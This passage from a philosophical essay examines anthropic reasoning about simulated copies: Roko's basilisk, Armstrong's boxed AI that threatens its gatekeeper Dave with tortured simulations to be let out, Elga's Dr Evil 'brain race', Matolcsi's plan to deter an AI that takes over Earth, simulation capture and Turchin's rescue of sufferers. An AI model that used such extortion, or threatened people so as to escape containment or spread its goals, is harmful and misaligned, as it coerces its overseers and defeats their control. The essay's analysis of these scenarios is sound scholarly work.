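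But the simulated people are supposed to suffer afterwards. If they all answer no and each suffers for a thousand years, as in Armstrong's story, the question takes up only about one hour in 9 million of their lives. Most of the experience in the simulated world is then torture, so the fact that the woman isn't being tortured is strong evidence that she isn't in that world. This reduces the factor to about 450.

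| What she counts | Factor | Credence, from a prior of one in a million |
|---|---|---|
| People asking the question | 1 | 0.0001% |
| Everyone alive | 10,000 | 1% |
| Waking hours, if the simulations stop after the question | 4 billion | 99.98% |
| Hours, if a thousand years of torture follow | about 450 | 0.05% |

The calculation gives answers from nearly zero to nearly one, depending on what she counts, so it can't be a good reason to rearrange her life. The self-indication assumption avoids the choice of reference class, but it favours the simulated world more strongly as the number of simulations grows. If 700,000 people asked the question in the ordinary world and 700 trillion asked it in the simulated one, the assumption would multiply the odds of the simulated world by a billion.

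The post's author raises another doubt in the comments. Exactly one person is the woman herself in either world, so perhaps a universe full of people asking her question doesn't make it more likely that *she* would be asking it. This resembles dadadarren's view that "I" is not a random sample. If this is right, the fact that she is asking is no evidence for the simulated world, and she keeps her prior. The argument would not reassure her much if she learnt that the simulations existed, because she would then be in a position like Dave's.

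### Any thought would do

The argument would work just as well with a different thought. Suppose one person in 10,000 is now wondering whether to put cumin in a lentil soup. A cook who wonders this could compare the ordinary world with one in which somebody has filled the universe with simulated cooks wondering the same thing, and her thought would favor the second by the same factor of 10,000. The author concedes that any hypothesis on which most people have exactly our thoughts would get this boost, and that this may even lead to solipsism, the view that only one's own mind exists.

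The cook chose her hypothesis to fit a thought she was already having. Before she thought about cumin, she had no more reason to expect simulations of that thought than of thousands of others. Suppose she gave a probability of 0.001 to the claim that somebody has filled the universe with people who all have one particular thought. If there were 10,000 equally likely candidates for that thought, the cumin version had a probability of only 0.0000001. If one person in 10,000 ordinarily has each thought, then her thinking about cumin multiplies that probability by 10,000, which brings it to 0.001. Her credence that she is in some such universe is therefore the same as before she thought about cumin.

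The same is true of the woman thinking about punishment, unless simulators are especially likely to choose that thought. The author believes they are, because people who answer yes to the question would have a reason to simulate others asking it. If so, her thought is some evidence that she is in a simulation. The strength of that evidence depends on whether anyone would have such a reason.

### Who would run the simulations

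Without the bargain, the AI no longer has its original reason for punishing people, which was to influence them. The author therefore needs another motive and, in reply to a commenter, suggests fear. Someone who suspects that she is simulated and will suffer if she answers no has an ordinary selfish reason to answer yes and start creating simulations.

This means the fear is justified only if enough people act on it. If most people with the necessary computing power answer yes, there are many simulations and everyone has something to fear, but if they all answer no, there are none and nobody has a reason to answer yes. A bank run works similarly, since people who expect one have a reason to withdraw their money and so bring it about. Even *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* allows that no could be self-confirming, though it considers yes more likely because many people remain disturbed by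 the idea and some will probably act on it.

However, worrying about the idea is very different from acting on it. One commenter on the forum calculation observed that nobody changes how much they invest in AI because of the basilisk. Another thought the question of whether to do everything one can was misleading, because a rational person would ask how much to divert from her other goals, and the answer could well be nothing.

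The people who matter most are those who could actually fill a universe with simulations, and they have the least to fear. Having that power is some evidence that they aren't simulated, because a simulator would need even more computing power to let a simulated person do the same, or would have to fake the results. The same commenter added that if such people did worry about being simulated, they would try to please their simulators, who probably wouldn't care what had happened to people long dead.

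The resources needed for the simulations are a problem for the simulators too. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests that an AI could save resources by punishing people in only a small, randomly chosen share of the universes where it exists. But this would also make the punishment less likely. If the AI punished people in one universe in a thousand, the prior for living in such a universe would be a thousand times lower, and on the forum calculation a credence of 1% would fall to about 0.001%.

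There are also other reasons to simulate people who are thinking about future AI. *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* mentions entertainment and research into alternative histories, but suggests that simulators want to learn who will hold power once advanced AI arrives. They could use this information for acausal trade, meaning deals between parties who can't communicate but can predict each other. One reader replied that nobody can yet be very sure such trade is possible. A historian studying the years before advanced AI would also simulate people worrying about it, and would have no reason to torture them. So even if the woman's thought is evidence that she is simulated, it is weaker evidence that anyone intends to punish her.

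### Opposite demands

Even someone who takes the danger seriously has to know what the simulator wants. Several people have compared the basilisk with Pascal's wager, the argument that you should believe in God because you risk so much by not believing if he exists. A familiar objection to the wager is that another god might punish people for believing in the first one. Similarly, another AI might torture people who *did* help to create the basilisk. One commenter on the forum calculation pointed out that you could be punished for neglecting so many different goals that you can't tell which to choose.

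Let *p* be the woman's credence that she is in a simulation that punishes people for refusing to help, and *p*′ her credence that she is in one that punishes them for helping. If both punishments cause harm T, and helping costs her C, she should help only if

(*p* − *p*′) × T > C.

If the two credences are equal, the left side is zero however terrible the punishment is. The factor of 10,000 doesn't favour either hypothesis, because a simulator who punishes helpers could also fill the universe with people asking her question. If both priors are one in a million, her credence in each rises to about 1%, and she still has no selfish reason to help.

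*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* objects that the comparison with Pascal is unfair, because his God is an arbitrary supposition, whereas people may well create a superintelligent AI within a few decades. This is a reason to take superintelligent AI seriously, but it also makes an AI that punishes helpers more likely, so it doesn't show that *p* is larger than *p*′.

### Goals that promote their own creation

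Some LessWrong writers have a better reply. People who believe an AI will punish them for not building it have a reason to build it, while people who believe it will punish them for building it have a reason not to. AIs whose goals promote their own creation should therefore be more common than AIs with the opposite goals, so the two possibilities don't cancel out.

Suppose this is right, and it makes the prior for an AI that punishes refusers one in a million and the prior for its opposite one in ten million. The forum calculation then gives a *p* of about 1% and a *p*′ of about 0.1%. The difference is 0.9 percentage points, so the woman should help if the torture is more than about 110 times as bad for her as helping.

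The reply is right that selection of this kind can happen. Chain letters that threaten bad luck to anyone who breaks the chain are far more common than letters that ask people to throw them away. But people copy the letter because of the threat, whether or not the bad luck ever comes. Likewise, the belief that a future AI will punish people might help to bring that AI about, but the punishment would come too late to help. The selection therefore favours AIs that people *expect* to punish them, and those AIs may never do so.

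A defender could answer that the AI's builders decide what it does, and might build in the punishment because they fear being punished. But they could protect themselves more easily by building an AI that punishes nobody. They would have a reason to include the punishment only if they feared that a rival group was about to build a punishing AI first, or that they were already in a simulation that rewarded them for including it. In either case, they would have to expect other people to give in too.

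A threat may also turn people against building the AI. When a commenter told Roko that threats of torture would send a mob with pitchforks to the institute working on such an AI, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. People have a much better reason to build an AI they expect to cure diseases than one they expect to torture them. If goals spread by giving people reasons to build the AIs that have them, helpful goals should spread more than cruel ones.

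The reply also doesn't help the woman choose between two AIs that both promote their own creation. Suppose two rival AIs would each punish anyone who doesn't help it and anyone who helps the other. Both are more likely than an AI that punishes its own creators, but she can't satisfy both, and she has no idea which of the two is more likely. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* answers that AIs clever enough to influence the past would also be clever enough to cooperate with one another. Perhaps they would, but she would still have to guess what they had agreed to demand of her.

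The same kind of selection would also tend to make the punishment milder. With the computing power needed to torture one person for 100,000 years, an AI could punish a thousand people for a hundred years each. Many people would be more afraid of a likely punishment of a hundred years than of a very unlikely one of 100,000. So an AI whose goals had spread because they influenced people would have a reason to run more simulations with shorter punishments. If it could influence people with a reward or a few unpleasant hours, it could run many more simulations, and a person in one of them would have much less to fear than Dave.

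## Copies made by others to change the odds

If Dave's chance of being a copy depends on how many copies there are, anyone who can make more copies can change that chance. The AI makes copies to frighten him, but someone on Dave's side could make them to protect him.

### The brain race

Elga points out that Dr Evil could have prepared for the PDF's message. He could have filled his battlestation with hundreds of brains in vats, kept each in the same state of mind as his own, and arranged to torture any that surrendered. Then, when the message arrived, it would have been rational for him to think that he was probably one of those brains and to refuse to surrender.

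Suppose Dr Evil has installed 300 brains and the PDF have made one duplicate of him. Then 302 people are reading the message, and by the indifference principle he has a 1 in 302 chance of being any given one of them. If he refuses, there is a 1 in 302 chance that the PDF will torture him, but if he surrenders, there is a 300 in 302 chance that his own machines will torture him.

The PDF could have made thousands more duplicates, and Dr Evil could have answered with millions more brains. If P is the number of PDF duplicates, E is the number of brains, and both sides' torture is equally bad, he should surrender only if

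P × T > E × T + L.

When both sides make many copies, the side with more nearly always gets its way. Elga is uncomfortable with the idea that the fate of the Earth should depend on this "brain race", a term he credits to Stephanie Lewis.

A referee objected that Dr Evil knows about the brains only because he remembers installing them, so if he trusts that memory, he should also believe he is the man who installed them. Elga replies, as he did about childhood memories, that every brain remembers the installation too.

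Dup must also remember installing the brains. If the PDF had made Dup from an old scan, he would lack that memory, so Dr Evil could tell from his own memory that he wasn't Dup and would need no more brains. The race can therefore continue only if each side keeps its copies up to date with what the other has done.

### Promising copies a reward

Dave has no brains in vats, but a commenter on Armstrong's post suggested that he could promise to make copies later. If he ever builds a superintelligent AI, he would have it use a good part of a galaxy's resources to simulate many copies of him at the terminal, hearing this same threat. Every copy that refuses to open the box would get a surprise party, followed by a blissful life. The boxed AI has only the computer it runs on, so these copies could greatly outnumber the ones it can punish. They count even though they come later, because Elga's principle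 covers different times as well as different people.

Suppose there are 1,000,000 copies that the AI will punish for refusing and 1,000,000,000 that Dave's future AI will reward for it. Including the original, 1,001,000,001 people hear the threat. If Dave refuses,

chance of torture = 1,000,000/1,001,000,001, or about 0.1%.

His chance of a reward is about 99.9%, and his chance of being the original is about one in a billion. Without the promise, he would have been almost certain to suffer the torture.

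Even a 0.1% chance of torture may be too high. Let M be the number of copies that get the reward, and R how good the reward is for one of them. If Dave gives in, he gets neither the torture nor the reward, and he loses L if he is the original. He should therefore refuse if

M × R + L > N × T.

Leaving L aside, he should refuse only if the torture is less than a thousand times as bad as the reward is good.

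| Harm of the torture, compared with the value of the reward | Expected gain from refusing | What Dave should do |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times as large | 0.99 × R | Refuse |
| 1,000 times as large | 0 | Either |
| 100,000 times as large | −99 × R | Give in |

If the torture and the reward both last a thousand years, Dave has to decide whether a year of torture is worse than a thousand very good years, and many people might say that it is. He could then promise more copies or longer lives, but the commenter admitted that the plan fails for someone who gives suffering far more weight than happiness. If no happiness can make up for torture, Dave can ignore R and is back to comparing N × T with L, because the extra copies make it a thousand times less likely both that he will be tortured and that he is the original, who could let the AI out.

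The AI could similarly promise that, once free, it will simulate a trillion Daves at the terminal and torture those who refuse. But it gets free only if the original Dave gives in, and exact copies would then give in too, leaving it nobody to torture. If Dave refuses, that is evidence that the AI never escaped and never made those copies. A causal decision theorist would ignore this evidence and ask how likely Dave already is to be one of them. Dave's own promise doesn't have this weakness, since his copies are supposed to exist in a world where the original refused. But another reader pointed out that to fill a galaxy with copies, Dave has to release some AI, and he has to be right that it is safe.

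### Keeping the promise

Suppose, years later, Dave has his safe AI. Nobody has tortured him or thrown him a party, so he concludes that he is the original. Making a billion copies would now take a lot of resources and do nothing for him. One LessWrong writer raised this objection to a plan in which everyone on a planet promises to create well-rewarded copies of themselves. The writer argued that once people learnt they weren't simulated, they would have better uses for the resources.

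Dave can foresee this at the terminal, which weakens his protection. Let k be the chance that the original keeps the promise. If Dave refuses, his chance of being tortured depends on k and on whether he uses the self-sampling or the self-indication formula.

| Chance that the original keeps the promise | Chance of torture, self-sampling formula | Chance of torture, self-indication formula |
|---|---|---|
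| 1 | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 50% | 0.2% |
| 0.01 | 99% | 9% |
| 0.001 | 99.9% | 50% |

Even a weak promise helps Dave a good deal under the self-indication formula, which gives more weight to the more crowded world where he keeps his word. Under the self-sampling formula, the promise protects him only as far as he can trust himself to keep it.

He could try to make himself more reliable, for example by delaying the reward until each copy has lived in the simulation for years and given its own order to make copies. When the original gave that order, he couldn't be sure that he was the original, so he would have a selfish reason to give it. But his AI would have to simulate a convincing world around each copy for years, whereas the original plan needed only a single room.

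The LessWrong writer's other objection is that if you are simulated, your own promise creates no copies. Someone outside the simulation must have made the same promise, and he may not think as you do. This is a serious problem if the AI has filled its computer with invented keepers who only roughly resemble Dave. It is less serious for an exact copy, who can infer from their shared state that the original made the same promise. But the original has to keep it years later, after many experiences the copy never had, so the copy can be much less confident that he kept the promise than that he made it.

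People might keep such a promise for the sake of others. In *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, David Matolcsi (2024) proposes making one to a hostile AI, an idea he traces to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson. If humanity builds a safe superintelligence and spreads through space, humanity should run many simulations of civilisations that fail to control their first powerful AI. It should give ten real planets to each simulated AI that spares the people on its planet, and at most a server to run on to any that harms them.

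An AI that takes over the real Earth would face the same uncertainty as Dave. By sparing humanity, it would give up one planet if its world is real and gain ten if its world is simulated. If it values each planet equally, it should spare humanity whenever it thinks the chance that it is simulated is above 1/11, or about 9%.

By the time anyone can run these simulations, the people running them are already safe. Matolcsi would devote resources to them anyway, to protect people in other possible worlds where humanity fails. The AI researcher Nate Soares has suggested that a successful civilisation might prefer to use its resources for something else. Matolcsi replies that a small number of people could provide what is needed, and he publicly commits to being one of them. That gives him a better reason to keep his word than Dave has, provided he still cares about those worlds when the time comes.

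The AI could also try to change the odds by making copies of its own. It might conquer the universe, simulate its own early life many times, and give every copy what it wants, however that copy treated the people around it. Matolcsi says he doesn't know how to reason about this strategy for an AI that mainly wants to survive, but he thinks sparing humanity would still take few enough resources to be worthwhile.

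### Simulation capture

Some writers suggest that copies could move a person from one place to another. *Universes Out of Sync* (Heinen 2022) describes a version by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which superintelligent AIs in separate universes merge into a single benevolent being. This being can't reach into other universes, but it can simulate the people in them. It makes a thousand copies of someone, lets the original die, and continues the copies' lives in a better place. Alexander calls this "simulation capture".

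He developed the idea from Armstrong's boxed AI. He suggests that if consciousness is a mathematical object, two exact copies may share one consciousness running in two places. When their experiences start to differ, the consciousness splits. So if an AI makes a million copies of you and then changes what they experience, 99.9999% of you ends up in the simulation.

Elga's principle doesn't imply this. On his account, each of the million and one people stays where he is and is unsure only which one he is. Capture also requires that making copies takes something away from the original. One reader asked Alexander whether a perfect replica of you on the Moon would immediately leave you half as conscious. It is hard to see how it could, since nothing in your brain would have changed.

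Heinen objects that nobody understands consciousness well enough to assume that it is mathematical. He also argues that small errors in a simulated universe would grow over time, and that an AI with no access to the real universe couldn't detect them. This is a practical problem for capture, because the copy has to match the original at death, after a lifetime in which errors could build up.

### Rescuing people from past suffering

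In *Back to the Future*, Turchin proposes using copies to help people who suffered long ago, or whom a hostile AI is torturing beyond our reach. In his first version, a benevolent AI makes a thousand copies of someone at a moment of agony and then relieves the copies' pain. A person in that state should think he is probably one of the copies, so he can expect relief with a probability of 1,000/1,001, or about 99.9%.

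This follows from the indifference principle, but it helps the sufferer by creating a thousand more people in agony. A commenter compared it to having children, abusing them while they are small and then stopping, because abused children everywhere would then have more reason to hope. Turchin accepted the objection and changed the plan so that the copies begin at the next moment, when they remember the pain but no longer feel it. He assumes that a person's next moment can be any moment of experience that includes a memory of this one, even if the two are not causally connected. If so, the sufferer should still expect relief.

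The change removes most of the new suffering, but Elga's principle no longer supports the rescue. In the first version, a thousand and one people are in pain and none of them knows which he is. In the second, only the original is in pain, so he can work out that he is the original. He goes on feeling the pain in the next moment, while a thousand other people remember a pain they never had. Creating them rescues him only if Turchin is right about personal identity. Someone who thinks that a person's next moment must be causally connected to this one will see no rescue.

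The numbers are also uncertain. Turchin says that one copy at each step could be enough, because the sufferer has an even chance of escaping each time. After ten steps, the chance that he is still in pain would be 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. But if the AI copies only the person who is still suffering, there are then ten rescued people and one in pain, and counting people gives a chance of 1 in 11. Turchin assumes elsewhere that only the number of copies matters, which seems to favour 1 in 11.

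The AI wouldn't know who had suffered, so Turchin proposes that it generate minds at random until it has covered every possible person, sharing the work with similar AIs in other universes. Hostile AIs could try to shift the odds back by making more copies of people in pain. Turchin assumes that benevolent AIs would have far more computing power, but says one hostile AI could still make the most copies of a single victim, chosen at random, if it spent a whole universe's resources on them. He warns against making an AI carry out the plan before it is superintelligent and has proved benevolent. He also says that using the resources to create happier people might do more good.

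Copies made to protect Dave would raise a milder version of the same moral problem, because a billion of them would be threatened with torture before their party. Matolcsi proposes that everyone in such a simulation should end up glad to have existed. That is a reasonable minimum, but Dr Evil would not meet it if he had to carry out his threat.

### Whether this is a reason not to count copies

Installing brains in another room changes what Dr Evil should believe about who he is, once he knows about them. It doesn't change who he is, and brains he had never heard of would make no difference, so the plan is less absurd than it seems. He can also foresee the change in his beliefs, just as O'Leary knows when someone shuts him in the boot that he will later lose track of the time. Dr Evil expects to lose track of who he is and wants the man in that position to refuse, so by installing the brains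 he is in effect committing himself in advance.

The race also continues if people stop assigning credences to being copies. If Dave follows Armstrong's anthropic decision theory and cares equally about everyone, he should still refuse when M × R + L is larger than N × T. Threats against ordinary hostages could produce the same kind of race. A kidnapper might threaten to kill ten people unless you comply, and someone else might offer to save a hundred if you refuse. That choice would be unpleasant, but its unpleasantness wouldn't be a reason to ignore the number of people at stake.

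Dave can escape the race if he cares only about the original or if, as Adlam allows, he gives no credence to being a copy. He would then have to ignore a billion happy copies as well as a million tortured ones. Weatherson's ranges help him less, because they don't let him be confident that he is the original when there are many copies.

People who already doubt the indifference principle can cite the brain race as another uncomfortable example, but it is not an independent argument against the principle. Turchin's rescue is a better reason for doubt, though mainly for doubting his view of personal identity. Someone can accept that Dave is probably a copy and still deny that new copies elsewhere would stop the original's pain.
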